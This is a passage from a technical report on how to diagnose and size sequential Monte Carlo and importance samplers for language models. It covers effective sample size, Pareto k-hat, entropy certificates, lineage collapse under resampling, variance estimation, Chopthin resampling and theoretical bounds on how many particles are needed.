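| 0 | 90.5% | 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 9.1% | 0.91 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.4% | 0.48 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.9 |

A stricter statistic from this family therefore doesn't help detect a region that the batch missed, and it can even give a better score to a worse sampler. Mousavi and Elvira used a two-dimensional target with five modes (separate peaks) and drew 500 points from each of five bell-curve proposals. The maximum-based number, supposedly the most cautious of these statistics, was 20% of the number of draws with one proposal on each mode, but 54% when the sampler had collapsed, with all five proposals on the same mode. ESS and perplexity correctly fell, but only slightly, from 79% to 73% and from 86% to 79%.

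The proposed remedy, the "effective number of proposals", takes the points' locations into account. It measures how far the weighted points from different proposals overlap, and it was about 5 in the spread-out case and 1 in the collapsed one. In a second experiment, an adaptive sampler started from the collapsed position. The standard version reached 3.6 modes on average, with an ESS of 62%. A version that relocated some proposals whenever the effective number fell too low reached 4.9, with an ESS of 60%. The measure doesn't help with simple importance sampling from a base model, because with a single proposal it is always 1.

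### The shape of the tail

The statistics so far describe the weights in hand. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, try to extrapolate from them. They take the largest weights, 20 out of 100 or in general the smaller of K/5 and 3√K, and fit a generalised Pareto distribution to them. Above a cut-off u, its density at weight w is

(1/s) × [1 + k(w − u)/s]^(−1/k − 1),

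where s sets the scale and k the shape. The larger k is, the more slowly the tail falls. The mean exists only for k below 1 and the variance only for k below 1/2. The diagnostic is the fitted value, written k̂ ("k-hat").

Vehtari and colleagues found importance sampling very stable for k̂ below 1/3, with errors growing as k̂ approaches 1/2. Between 0.5 and 0.7, they still got usable estimates after smoothing, which replaces the largest weights with values expected from the fitted curve. Above 0.7, they recommend a warning. *Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo* (Tan, Walker and Everitt, 2026) reports the 0.5 and 0.7 thresholds from the version of Vehtari and colleagues' paper published in 2024. The software guide *Pareto-khat diagnostics* lists functions for computing a threshold and a minimum sample size.

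Twenty weights are few for estimating a tail, so Vehtari and colleagues pull the estimate towards 0.5 as if ten further observations supported that value. At K = 100 the raw estimate must therefore exceed 0.8 for the reported one to exceed 0.7. Unlike ESS, the method can account for the quantity being estimated, by fitting the tail of h × w instead of w.

The thresholds should be interpreted differently for language models. If rewards lie between 0 and some maximum, the weights of base-model draws cannot exceed exp(β × maximum). A bounded weight has a finite variance, and its true tail shape is zero or negative. A k̂ of 0.9 then means that, over the range the draws have reached, the weights are growing as they would under a distribution with infinite variance, and that the draws have probably not come near the cap.

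Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, β is 10, and the base model's probability density falls by a factor of e for each 0.1 of reward. The potential rises by the same factor, so the target spreads evenly over all rewards. The best of 100 draws typically has a reward of about 0.5, so about half the target lies above every reward in the batch. Below the cap of about 22,000, the weights follow a Pareto distribution with k = 1 (in general, k is β/λ if the density falls as exp(−λ × reward)). After the pull towards 0.5, k̂ should come out around 0.83 and trigger the warning. Here k̂ does give information about texts that nobody drew, because the trend in the drawn weights continues beyond them. ESS would usually be between 5 and 20, low enough to raise an alarm too.

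The worked example has no such trend. When the batch contains no rare text, the 20 largest weights are identical, so there is no tail to fit. We can give the method a tail by having the potentials of ordinary texts vary evenly between 0.9 and 1.1. The true shape of that tail is −1, which the adjustment turns into about −0.5. This is far below every threshold, even though the batch still misses half the target.

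k̂ and ESS also have no fixed relationship. Tan and colleagues recorded both while moving gradually from a standard normal proposal towards several targets. At the high ESS that people usually aim for between SMC steps, k̂ was negative when the target was narrower than the proposal, and most likely to lie between 0.5 and 0.7 when the target was wider. They also tried smoothing the weights inside SMC and found minimal benefit, because the sequence of intermediate targets already provides most of the variance reduction.

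### What the entropy statistic certifies

Entropy has one use that the other statistics lack, thanks to results that Phan and colleagues published in October 2026. They study

D = log K − H = W1 log(K W1) + … + WK log(K WK),

which is 0 for equal weights and log K when one text has everything. As K grows, D approaches KL(target ‖ proposal). At finite K they prove two inequalities about its mean over batches:

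- KL(output ‖ proposal) ≤ mean of D
- mean of D < KL(target ‖ proposal) + log 2

The theorems allow weights that are unbounded and have infinite variance, but they assume independent draws from one proposal, which rules out SMC with resampling. They also assume that the target has the same support as the proposal, which rules out pass/fail potentials that give some texts weight zero.

To prove the upper bound on the output's divergence, we compare two ways of picking a text from a batch, by weight and uniformly at random. The KL divergence between the two joint distributions of batch and picked text is exactly the mean of D. If we keep only the picked text, picking by weight gives the sampler's output, and picking uniformly gives an ordinary draw from the proposal. Discarding information can't increase a KL divergence, so the divergence between the output and the proposal is at most the mean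 of D.

For the other inequality, Phan and colleagues split the same divergence into two parts. The picked text, given the rest of the batch, contributes at most KL(target ‖ proposal), and the rest of the batch contributes at most log 2, or 0.69 nats. This constant is probably larger than necessary, since they found no excess above 0.15 in a search over several families of distributions and a million random pairs.

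What this certifies is closeness to the base model. It says nothing about closeness to the target, and the worked example separates the two (all figures in nats):

| K | Mean of D | Output from base model | Target from base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 2.76 |
| 1,000 | 1.97 | 1.88 | 2.76 |
| 10,000 | 2.69 | 2.67 | 2.76 |

At K = 100, the certificate bounds the output's divergence from the base model at 0.37 nats, close to the true value of 0.31. At K = 1, the bound is zero. A sampler that has barely moved from the base model will always get a good certificate, whether the target is close to that model or the sampler failed to find it.

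The certificate is still useful to a developer who wants to limit how far selection by reward shifts a model's behaviour. The earlier guarantee, by Aminian and colleagues, uses only K, β and the range of the reward. With the same ratio of 999 between largest and smallest weight, it gives 4.51 nats at K = 100, barely better than the trivial limit of log 100, or 4.61. Phan and colleagues tested soft best-of-N on eight possible outputs, few enough to compute the true divergence. The mean of D followed it closely whether high rewards went to common outputs or to rare ones, while the older bound was the same in every case. They also provide a lower bound on the output's divergence from the base model. To estimate it, one places returned texts in fresh batches and averages the log of K times the probability of selecting them again.

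The second inequality is more informative about the target when the mean of D is large. Subtracting log 2 from the mean gives a lower bound on KL(target ‖ proposal), so a mean of 1.97 at K = 1,000 proves that this divergence is at least 1.28 nats. At K = 100 the mean is only 0.37, so the bound is negative and uninformative. Repeating the calculation with a larger K would also be sensible. A rise in the mean from 0.37 to 1.97 shows that the smaller sampler was far from its limit, but even if the mean does not change, both samplers could be missing a region too rare for either to reach.

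These results concern the mean of D, which the user has to estimate. In tests with bell-shaped distributions on 1,000 points, Phan and colleagues found that 16 batches were enough for a reliable upper bound and 64 were enough to track the mean very closely. Sixteen batches are less reliable in the worked example. With 100 draws per batch, all 16 miss the rare text in 20% of cases, and every D is then zero. In 54% of cases the average over the 16 batches falls below 0.31, so it is too low to be an upper bound. With 64 batches, the chance of missing the rare text entirely falls to about 0.2%, but the standard error is still 0.14 nats. A developer auditing a fixed K before deployment might accept the 6,400 draws this takes for one prompt, but a user with a single batch of 100 sees D = 0 nine times out of ten.

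## What does resampling conceal?

After resampling, an SMC sampler gives all K particles the same weight. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* sets this weight to the mean of the old weights, which keeps the estimate of Z unbiased. Equal weights return ESS to its maximum of K, so ESS reflects only the tokens drawn since the last resampling step. If a sampler last resamples at token 900 of a 1,000-token text, the final ESS reflects only the last 100 tokens.

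The earlier example of a rare text that needs three particular choices in a row shows how resampling turns uneven weights into uneven numbers of copies. When ten of the 100 particles have made the first choice, the perfect twist function weights them so heavily that ESS falls to about 31. If the sampler then uses multinomial resampling, which draws each new particle independently, ESS rises to 100. But about 55 of the new particles are copies of the same ten, and more than half of the other 90 have left no copies. Only about 45 of the original 100 particles still have descendants, and no later step can raise that number.

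### Collapse with equal weights

Multinomial resampling eliminates lineages even when all K particles have equal weight. Each draw misses a given particle with probability 1 − 1/K, so all K draws miss it with probability (1 − 1/K)^K, or about 37% for large K. *Keep the Lineages Alive* (Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule, in which a lineage holding a share W of the total weight survives with probability 1 − (1 − W)^K. With 16 equally weighted particles from separate lineages, 10.3 lineages survive on average, but ESS is 16 both before and after resampling.

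Repeated resampling eventually leaves a single lineage. To see how fast, trace two particles backwards. At each resampling event they have the same parent with probability 1/K. With j lineages left there are j(j − 1)/2 pairs, so the wait for the next merger is about 2K / (j(j − 1)) events. Adding up these waits from j = K down to j = 2 gives

2K × (1 − 1/K) = 2(K − 1),

or 62 events for K = 32. The last two lineages account for 32 of them, and most of the loss comes much earlier. By the same approximation, about seven of the 32 original particles still have descendants after eight events, and about four after sixteen.

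Jacob, Murray and Rubenthaler (2013), in *Path storage in the particle filter*, prove a related result for unequal weights. (A particle filter is SMC used to track something that changes over time, such as a robot's position.) If the weights stay within fixed limits and resampling is multinomial, the expected number of steps back to the common ancestor is at most a constant times K log K, regardless of the run's length. They suspect, but haven't proved, that equal weights give the slowest collapse. The resulting family tree has a long, unbranched trunk and a small crown of recent branches. For a language model, the trunk is an opening that all K texts share word for word.

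This matters more for generating text than for tracking. Jacob and colleagues cite results showing that a filter's error about the latest state stays constant over time under mild conditions, while its error about whole paths typically grows at least quadratically. Someone tracking a robot mostly needs its present position, but a language-model sampler returns the whole path, and the opening of a text often determines what can follow.

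Systematic resampling avoids this loss when the weights are equal. It lays the normalised weights end to end along a line of length 1, places K evenly spaced marks on the line from a random starting point, and copies each particle once for every mark on its segment. With equal weights, every segment gets exactly one mark. But samplers that resample only when the ESS is low never resample equal weights, and a particle with weight W below 1/K still disappears with probability 1 − KW. In the three-choice example, systematic resampling would keep about 55 of the 100 original particles, against 45 for multinomial resampling. Jacob and colleagues also found in simulations that ancestry trees under such schemes grow much as they do under multinomial resampling.

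### What the texts of one run are worth

Lineage collapse doesn't by itself make the output distribution wrong. In the earlier example, where each run copies one exact sample a hundred times, taking one text from each of many runs gives independent samples from the target.

The K texts from one run are not independent, because resampling can give them shared ancestors. After sixteen resampling events with 32 equal-weight particles, two randomly chosen final texts share an original ancestor with probability 1 − (31/32)^16, or about 40%. If that ancestor already determines whether the reply refuses the request, the 32 texts estimate the refusal rate only about as well as 2.4 independent texts would, even though ESS is 32. Getting 32 independent texts takes 32 runs, which generate 1,024 texts in total. According to *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference*, resampled texts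 are less diverse because of their shared history but tend to represent the target better.

With unequal weights, collapse can also be a symptom of a wrong output distribution. Suppose only one early particle has a good opening, and it gets nearly all the weight. Resampling then fills the population with its descendants, and the returned text depends on which good opening happened to be sampled, much as it does in importance sampling with one dominant weight. A low ESS just before resampling would be a warning sign, but the final ESS doesn't reflect it. So it makes sense to log ESS before each resampling step as well as at the end.

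### Measuring ancestry

The simplest measure is the number of original particles, or founders, that still have descendants. Each particle carries its founder's index, which the sampler copies along with the text, so this needs no extra calls to the model. Storing the family tree also takes little memory. *Ancestry Tree Clustering for Particle Filter Diversity Maintenance* (2025) explains that the tree for K particles has at most 2K nodes if the program removes dead branches and merges every node that has a single child.

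No statistic of the weights can replace this count because, as Ahmadi and colleagues point out, any set of weights is compatible with any number of surviving founders from 1 to K. But the count can also mislead. Two founders count separately even if they drew the same first tokens, and the descendants of one founder may have diverged widely. *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling*, an earlier paper by Ahmadi and colleagues, therefore also counts how many complete texts remain after merging exact duplicates. Counting ancestors from a later step would suit replies that nearly all begin with the same stock phrase, and *Adaptive online variance estimation in particle filters* (2022) describes indices that record a particle's ancestor at any chosen step.

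A plain count of surviving founders treats a founder with one descendant the same as a founder with thirty. Summing the normalised weights within each lineage and applying the ESS formula to the totals gives an effective number of founders, which corrects for this. In the equal-weight example with 32 particles and sixteen resampling events, about four founders survive, but their effective number is about 2.4, the same as the number of independent texts computed above.

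A sampler can keep all its founders and still be inaccurate. Simple importance sampling never resamples, so all its lineages survive. In the original worked example with K = 100, it keeps all 100 founders but misses half the target in nine runs out of ten.

### Estimating variance from one run

Ancestry also makes it possible to estimate a sampler's variance without running it again. Lee and Whiteley (2015), in *Variance estimation in the particle filter*, do this with the founder indices. Let h be the quantity of interest, and suppose the final K particles have equal weights. For large K, their estimate of the variance of the average of h is close to

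sum over founders of [share of particles × (mean h of its descendants − overall mean h)]².

Without resampling every particle is its own founder, and this is nearly the ordinary estimate for independent draws.

Suppose 32 texts descend from three founders, with 16, 10 and 6 descendants. All 16 texts in the largest family are toxic, as are 2 of the 10 and 3 of the 6, so 21 of the 32 texts (66%) are toxic overall. Treating the texts as independent gives a standard error of 8 percentage points. The formula gives about 23 points, because most of the difference in toxicity is between families.

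The same method estimates the variance of the sampler's estimate of Z, relative to Z². With n resampling steps and d descendants for each founder, the result is approximately

(1/K²) × [sum over founders of (d − 1)²] − n/K.

The first term measures how unequal the families are. Multinomial resampling makes them unequal even when the weights are equal, and subtracting n/K roughly removes this effect. The remainder reflects real differences in weight. Lee and Whiteley prove that their estimators converge to the correct large-sample variances as K grows. They also prove that, for every K, the variance estimate multiplied by the square of the estimated Z is an unbiased estimate of the variance of the unnormalised average. *Variance Estimation in Adaptive Sequential Monte Carlo* (2019) extends the large-sample result to samplers that adjust their settings as they run.

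The method fails when only one founder is left. That founder's share is then 1 and its descendants' mean equals the overall mean, so the estimated variance of every average is zero. The estimate therefore looks perfect when the particles are least independent. For Z, the exact formula then gives a relative variance of 1, whatever the true value is. Even before that, *Adaptive online variance estimation in particle filters* reports poor accuracy and high variability once only a few founders remain. The 23 points in the example above, which has three founders, are therefore a rough figure.

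*Numerically stable online estimation of variance in particle filters* (2017) avoids the breakdown by grouping particles by a more recent ancestor, a fixed number of steps back. *Adaptive online variance estimation in particle filters* lets that number of steps vary. Both methods leave out variation from before the cut-off. This does little harm if early random choices stop mattering, as they often do in tracking, but the first sentence of a reply can decide its final reward. *Variance estimation for Sequential Monte Carlo Algorithms* (2022) instead samples other possible ancestries backwards from the final particles. This also looks hard to transfer to text, because joining the beginning of one reply to the end of another makes a new reply that the model would have to score from scratch.

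The remaining option is to run the whole sampler many times and compute the variance across runs. This takes a lot of compute, but it doesn't depend on ancestry. Neither this variance nor the single-run estimates can reveal a region that every run misses.

### Lineages in a language-model sampler

Two papers from 2026 measure the same method, one looking at its weights and the other at its lineages. *Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models* weights each particle by the model's confidence in the tokens it has filled in. It reports final ESS values between 2.65 and 3.52 with four particles, using LLaDA-1.5 on two mathematics and two programming benchmarks.

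The sampler's design partly explains why no single text dominated. The sampler checks ESS once per block of tokens and resamples if ESS is below 2, which resets it to 4. If the paper's ESS readings came after the last check, none could have been below 2.

Ahmadi and colleagues ran the method with 16 particles on LLaDA-1.5 and Dream-7B, generating 256-token texts in eight blocks, and counted the surviving founders. Depending on the benchmark, an average of 2.7 to 10.4 founders survived with LLaDA-1.5, and 1.1 to 1.9 with Dream-7B. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Dream-7B's 16 particles ended as an average of only 1.2 different texts per problem.

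This collapse was much faster than equal weights would produce. With 16 equal weights, a resampling event leaves an average of 5.7 particles without offspring. On GSM8K, the average was 9.1 for LLaDA-1.5 and 11.7 for Dream-7B. These runs show that the method can lose nearly all its lineages, which the published ESS values could not have revealed. Since they used 16 particles, they don't establish whether the four-particle runs also collapsed.

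Losing a lineage matters most if it would have done well later, and that seems to be common. In *Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, the leading particle changed between the start and end of 27.6% of blocks. Ahmadi and colleagues computed the probability that multinomial resampling would have deleted lineages that ended in a correct answer, given their recorded weights. For each GSM8K problem that LLaDA-1.5 solved under the original method, they took the correct lineage most at risk, at the point where its risk was highest. The median probability of deletion was 0.63. This overstates the risk of losing the correct answer altogether, since other correct lineages may have been safer, but it leaves out the lineages that resampling did delete.

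### Two resamplers that keep more lineages

Both papers by Ahmadi and colleagues replace the usual resampling step with Chopthin, a scheme that Gandy and Lau published in 2016. Instead of making the weights equal, Chopthin limits the ratio between the largest and the smallest. It computes a threshold a from the current weights and then treats each particle according to its weight:

- Below a, the particle survives with probability weight/a, and a survivor's weight rises to a.
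- In the middle range, the particle passes through unchanged.
- Above the middle range, the scheme splits the particle into copies that share its weight.

Both papers set the maximum ratio to 3 + √8, or about 5.8, which guarantees an ESS of about K/2 after resampling when K is large. If the largest weight is less than about 2.9 times the smallest, resampling changes nothing. On average, the total weight of a particle's offspring equals its old weight, so the target stays the same. The unequal weights carry over into later steps, so the final ESS retains some information from before the last resampling.

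*Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* compared the scheme with systematic resampling, using 32 particles on three models and five benchmarks. Its main measure is coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct final text. Coverage rose in 13 of the 15 model-benchmark combinations, stayed level in one and fell in one. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, runs ended with an average of 15.2 different texts, compared with 13.0 under systematic resampling. A variant that used Chopthin's offspring numbers but then reset the weights also kept 15.2 and achieved about half the improvement in coverage. This variant isn't a valid sampler for the target, because resetting the weights removes the correction that keeps the averages right.

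These gains are mostly in the set of texts, not in the single text the sampler returns. When Ahmadi and colleagues drew the final text in proportion to weight, as sampling from the target requires, Chopthin had higher accuracy than systematic resampling in seven combinations, lower in six and the same in two. Their larger accuracy gains, of up to 10.6 percentage points, came from combining Chopthin with a vote among the different texts. They note that the vote's winner is not a sample from the target.

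*Keep the Lineages Alive* adds a weight floor that raises every weight below 1/K of the maximum to that level before each possible resampling step. This changes the target, because resampling then preserves the raised weights instead of the original ones. With 16 particles, the floor can shift up to 48% of the total weight at one step. In the GSM8K runs with LLaDA-1.5, the particles at the floor held only 5.7% of the weight on average, which limits how much weight the floor moved. The effect can still build up, since the raised weights carry forward into the next block.

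The paper tested each resampling scheme with and without the floor on those 1,319 problems:

| Resampling | Same target | Surviving founders (of 16) | Different texts | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multinomial | yes | 5.2 | 7.8 | 90.8% |
| Systematic | yes | 6.2 | 8.4 | 90.8% |
| Chopthin | yes | 7.5 | 9.7 | 92.9% |
| Multinomial + floor | no | 6.3 | 8.8 | 92.5% |
| Systematic + floor | no | 7.6 | 9.5 | 93.6% |
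| Chopthin + floor | no | 10.0 | 11.3 | 94.2% |

Systematic resampling kept one more lineage than multinomial resampling, but coverage did not change, so an extra lineage doesn't necessarily include a correct answer. Across both models, all benchmarks and two kinds of reward, Chopthin with the floor raised coverage over multinomial resampling in all twelve comparisons, by 1.8 to 25.6 points, and the 95% interval excluded zero in eleven. When a separate reward model chose the final text, accuracy rose in eleven comparisons, but six of the twelve intervals included zero.

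The most collapsed case, Dream-7B on GSM8K, is harder to interpret. Chopthin alone, which preserves the target, raised the number of surviving founders only from 1.06 to 1.10, and coverage fell from 78.5% to 77.3%. Adding the floor, which alters the target, raised them to 4.4 founders and 89.9%. The weights were probably so uneven that any resampler that followed them had to drop nearly every particle. If so, the floor would help because the model's confidence is a poor guide to correctness, which is a fault of the target rather than the sampler. Coverage, accuracy and the number of lineages can't show whether the target or the sampler is at fault, because none of them measures how far the output distribution is from the target.

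## How many samples does an accurate approximation need?

Another approach is to calculate the required K in advance. For simple importance sampling, Chatterjee and Diaconis show that, under a condition omitted here, about exp(KL) samples are both necessary and sufficient, where KL is the divergence of the target from the proposal. The omitted condition explains why this estimate is too low in the original worked example, where the divergence is 2.76 nats and exp(2.76) is about 16. The base model needs about 1,000 draws on average to produce one rare text, so with K = 16 the sampler returns a rare text in only 1.6% of runs, compared with 50% under the target.

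### The theorem in both directions

The condition concerns the log ratio log[σ(y) / q(y)], whose average over texts from the target is the KL divergence. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove an upper and a lower limit on what K samples can achieve when the estimate is the plain mean of h × w / Z. Their stopping-rule theorem uses the same estimate.

- Suppose K = exp(KL + m), and the mean square of h under the target is at most 1. Then the mean absolute error is at most exp(−m/4) + 2√P, where P is the probability that a target text has a log ratio above KL + m/2.
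- Suppose K = exp(KL − m), and h is the constant 1. Then the chance that the estimate reaches 1 − δ is at most exp(−m/2) + P′ / (1 − δ), where P′ is the probability that a target text has a log ratio of KL − m/2 or less.

The lower limit exists because the proposal rarely produces texts with a large ratio σ / q. Texts with a ratio above r have a total probability of at most 1/r under the proposal, since otherwise their total under the target would exceed 1. If nearly all texts drawn from the target have a ratio near exp(KL), a batch of far fewer than exp(KL) samples from the proposal probably contains none of them.

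Both statements are informative only when P and P′ are small, which requires nearly all target texts to have a log ratio close to the average. In the worked example, half the target has a log ratio of −0.69 and the other half 6.21, so no text is near the average of 2.76. P stays at one half until KL + m/2 reaches 6.21, which happens at K = 15,800, and the error guarantee falls to 0.1 only at K = 158,000. The lower limit is just as weak here. For a single draw, it implies only that the estimate has at most an 81% chance of reaching 90% of the true value, while the actual chance is 0.1%.

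A pass/fail potential with the base model as proposal is the opposite case. Every target text has the same ratio, 1/Z, so the log ratio doesn't vary and exp(KL) is exactly 1/Z, the average number of draws needed for one pass.

Most problems lie in between. In Chatterjee and Diaconis's binomial example, each of 100 independent choices has probability 0.5 under the proposal and 0.7 under the target. The KL divergence is 8.2 nats, so the predicted sample size, exp(KL), is about 3,700. But the log ratio has a standard deviation of 3.9, and moving one standard deviation either way gives sample sizes from 77 to 180,000. As the number of choices grows, the divergence grows in proportion to it, while the standard deviation grows only with its square root. The range on a logarithmic scale therefore becomes narrower relative to the divergence.

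These limits apply to averages over the whole target. To estimate the probability of a rare event with small relative error, Chatterjee and Diaconis replace the target with the target restricted to that event. If the target is the base model, the KL divergence is zero and one sample is enough by the limits for averages. But for a harm that occurs in one text out of 10,000, the restricted target has a divergence of log 10,000, so estimating the harm's probability takes about 10,000 samples.

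### From estimates to the returned text

The theorem concerns estimates, but a user of these samplers usually wants one text from the right distribution. A lemma by Golowich and colleagues connects the two. Write Ẑ for the sampler's estimate of Z, which in simple importance sampling is the mean weight of the batch. If each run counts in proportion to its Ẑ, then the returned texts follow the target exactly. The output distribution is wrong only because all runs count equally, and it follows that

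total variation(output, target) ≤ ½ × the mean of |Ẑ/Z − 1|.

In the worked example with K = 100, the right-hand side is 0.45 and the true distance is 0.41. Chatterjee and Diaconis's error bound with h = 1 applies to the same mean, so half of it also bounds the error of the returned text.

### The χ² version

A second theory uses the χ² divergence in place of KL. Agapiou and colleagues proved that importance sampling is accurate once K is large compared with 1 + χ². The variance of Ẑ/Z is exactly χ²/K, whether or not the log ratio is concentrated. In the worked example 1 + χ² is 250, so K = 25,000 gives Ẑ a relative standard deviation of 10%. K = 250 would not be enough, because 78% of batches of that size contain no rare text.

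The quantity 1 + χ² is never smaller than exp(KL), and it can greatly overestimate the number of samples needed. For the 100 choices, it is 1.16 to the power 100, or 2.8 million, while exp(KL) is 3,700. It is so much larger because it averages σ / q rather than the logarithm of σ / q. Texts with about 84 favoured choices contribute most to the average of σ / q, though a typical target text has 70. When the log ratio is concentrated, exp(KL) is the better guide to the order of magnitude, but a multiple of 1 + χ² is safer when the target has a few kinds of text with very different ratios.

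The two theories can also agree on how fast the required sample size grows. *Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of extreme events in systems with random noise. As the noise shrinks, the events become rarer, and the relative standard deviation of a standard sampler grows like the noise level to the power −1/4. The required sample size grows like the square of the relative standard deviation, so like the noise level to the power −1/2. The KL theory gives the same rate with fewer assumptions, but with different constants.

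### Growth with length

KL divergence adds up over tokens. By the chain rule, the divergence of the target from the base model is the sum, over positions in the text, of the average divergence between their next-token distributions, where the average is over openings drawn from the target. If each position contributes a similar amount, KL grows in proportion to length and exp(KL) grows exponentially. For the choices above, each of which contributes 0.082 nats:

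| Choices | KL (nats) | exp(KL) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.2 | 3,700 |
| 200 | 16.5 | 14 million |
| 400 | 32.9 | 2 × 10¹⁴ |

This exponential growth doesn't happen with every reward. If φ is exp(β × reward) and rewards lie between 0 and 1, KL can't exceed β however long the text is, because the potential of the best text is at most exp(β) times that of the worst. With β = 10, exp(KL) is at most about 22,000. Exponential growth requires a potential that accumulates as the text gets longer. One example is the base probability raised to a power, whose logarithm has one term per token. Another is a rule that every sentence must satisfy separately.

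### A guarantee for SMC

SMC is supposed to avoid this growth by correcting a little at each step. Golowich and colleagues proved in March 2026 that it can, under two conditions. Their theorem covers the version that extends particles with the base model and resamples at every step. In this report's notation,

total variation(output, target) ≤ √(C/K) × (H + the sum of √χ²ₜ over t = 1, …, H − 1).

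- K is the number of particles.
- H is the number of steps (no longer the entropy). A step may be one token or a block of tokens.
- C is the largest factor by which any single step can raise a text's expected potential. It is also the largest ratio between the target's probability for a next step and the base model's.
- χ²ₜ compares two distributions over the first t steps, the target's own and the one the sampler aims for, which is proportional to p0 × ψ. It measures the error of the twist function ψ.

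If ψ* is the perfect twist, then

χ²ₜ = (average of ψ/ψ*) × (average of ψ*/ψ) − 1,

with both averages over partial texts from the target. This is zero when ψ is perfect or wrong only by a constant factor.

C depends on whether a text is rare because of one token or because of several choices in sequence. When the first token alone decides the outcome, as in one version of the worked example, it multiplies the expected potential by 500. With H = 1, the bound then reaches 0.1 at K = 50,000. When the same rarity comes from three choices of probability 0.1 each, no choice multiplies the expected potential by more than 9.9, and with a perfect twist the bound reaches 0.1 at about K = 8,900.

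Real texts have many more steps. Take H = 64, C = 2 and a perfect twist, so that every χ²ₜ is zero. The bound is 64 × √(2/K), and to reach 0.1 it needs

K = 2 × 64² / 0.1² = 819,200.

Language-model samplers commonly use tens of particles. At K = 32 the bound is 16, which is uninformative because total variation can't exceed 1. The bound first drops below 1 at K = 8,192.

819,200 particles are sufficient, but probably far more than necessary. The proof gives a bound half as large as the stated one, which reduces the number to 204,800. The proof also adds the errors of the 64 steps as if they all pointed in the same direction. With a perfect twist the errors are uncorrelated, so one can compound their variances instead. The relative variance of Ẑ is then at most (1 + (C − 1)/K)^H − 1, and by the lemma about 1,630 particles are enough.

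This shortcut fails for imperfect twists. Golowich and colleagues construct an example in which every χ²ₜ is at most 2, but for H = 64 the variance of an intermediate estimate is at least about 4 billion divided by K. Earlier analyses relied on such variances, so they could require exponentially many particles in cases where the new theorem doesn't.

χ² has the weakness here that it had for importance sampling, since a few badly scored texts can make it enormous. Suppose that at each intermediate step the twist is a million times too low for one target text in 10,000, and right for the rest. Each χ²ₜ is then about 100, and the bound needs 96 million particles to reach 0.1. Golowich and colleagues give a second bound that treats such texts as a small probability of failure:

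total variation ≤ H × √(MC/K) + the sum over steps of the probability that a target text has σₜ/σ̂ₜ of M or more.

Here σₜ is the target's distribution over the first t steps, σ̂ₜ is the one the sampler aims for, and M is any number from 1 upwards. With M = 1, the badly scored texts add only 0.006 to the error, and about 930,000 particles are enough. But with M fixed at 1, the bound never falls below 0.006, however many particles are used.

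### What more particles cannot avoid

Even with a perfect twist, the number of samples needed still depends on text length. Golowich and colleagues show this with texts made of zeros and ones. The base model picks each digit with equal probability, and every 1 doubles the final potential, so each digit is a 1 with probability 2/3 under the target. SMC lowers that probability by about 4/(27K), because the bias of soft best-of-N against high-scoring texts recurs at every step. Over H digits, these biases add up to an error of order √H / K, so K must grow at least as fast as √H to keep the error small.

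The constants in this example are small, however. With H = 64, the error is about 0.03 at K = 32 and about 0.1 at K = 10, whereas the general guarantee requires hundreds of thousands of particles to ensure an error of 0.1. Difficult cases need a number somewhere in between, and Golowich and colleagues leave open the best possible dependence on H.

A different sampler removes the bias. With a perfect twist, a single particle that draws each token from the twist-induced proposal follows the target exactly. Golowich and colleagues use rejection sampling to bring this proposal into SMC. They pick a surviving partial text at random, extend it with the base model, and keep the result with probability ψ(new) / (η ψ(old)), repeating until they have K particles. The constant η must be at least the largest factor by which one step can raise ψ. Weights are no longer divided by their total across particles,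 and the bound becomes the sum of √χ²ₜ divided by √K, which is zero for a perfect twist. If every intermediate χ²ₜ is 1 and H is 64, this version needs about 400,000 particles for a bound of 0.1, compared with 3.2 million for ordinary SMC with C = 2. However, each particle requires about η times as many model calls.

Another modification relies on runs weighted by Ẑ being unbiased. After each run, the sampler accepts the text with probability proportional to Ẑ and otherwise starts again. If the twist is always within a fixed factor of its true value, the number of particles then grows only with the logarithm of the desired accuracy, but setting the acceptance probability requires knowing that factor.

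Golowich and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of particles needed by any method without lookahead, meaning one that chooses its particles at step t without using twist values from later steps. This includes SMC and the rejection version. Even if C is 2 and the twist is always within a factor of e³, or about 20, of the truth, log H / (4 log log H) particles are not enough for long texts. With that many particles, any such method can have a probability below H^(−1/5) of producing a text from a set that holds half the target probability. So no fixed number of particles can guarantee an accurate approximation at every length. But the bound grows very slowly. It is about 1 for H = 10,000 and reaches 10 only when H is near 10⁹³, so it matters little in practice at present lengths. Whether much larger numbers of particles are necessary is unknown.

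### Errors measured one step at a time

Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, measure the twist's error differently. A perfect twist's value for a partial text equals its average value after one more step from the base model. The Bellman error ε is the smallest number for which the value and the average agree within a factor of 1 + ε for every partial text. Zhu and Lu also assume that no step changes the twist by more than a factor of L in either direction. This excludes pass/fail potentials, because their final value can drop to zero.

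With the base model as proposal, they prove that SMC reaches a total variation of δ if

K ≥ L⁶ × H × (1 + ε)^(6(H − 1)) / (2δ).

They also show that any algorithm limited to sampling from the base model and querying the twist needs a running time of order (1 + ε)^(2H/3) in the worst case, if it is to guarantee a total variation of 1/3. If only L is known, the corresponding order is L^(2H/3). Both results are exponential in length unless ε is about 1/H or smaller. For H = 64, L = 2 and δ = 0.1:

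| Bellman error ε | Sufficient K for SMC | Factor in the lower limit | One guided particle: total variation at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,480 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 30,000 | 1.04 | 0.13 |
| 0.01 | 880,000 | 1.5 | no useful limit |
| 0.1 | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 58 | no useful limit |

At ε = 0.1, the sufficient number and the lower limit differ by about 18 orders of magnitude, so the table doesn't show how many particles such a twist needs. The sufficient number also grows as the sixth power of L. With L = 10 and a perfect twist, it is 320 million.

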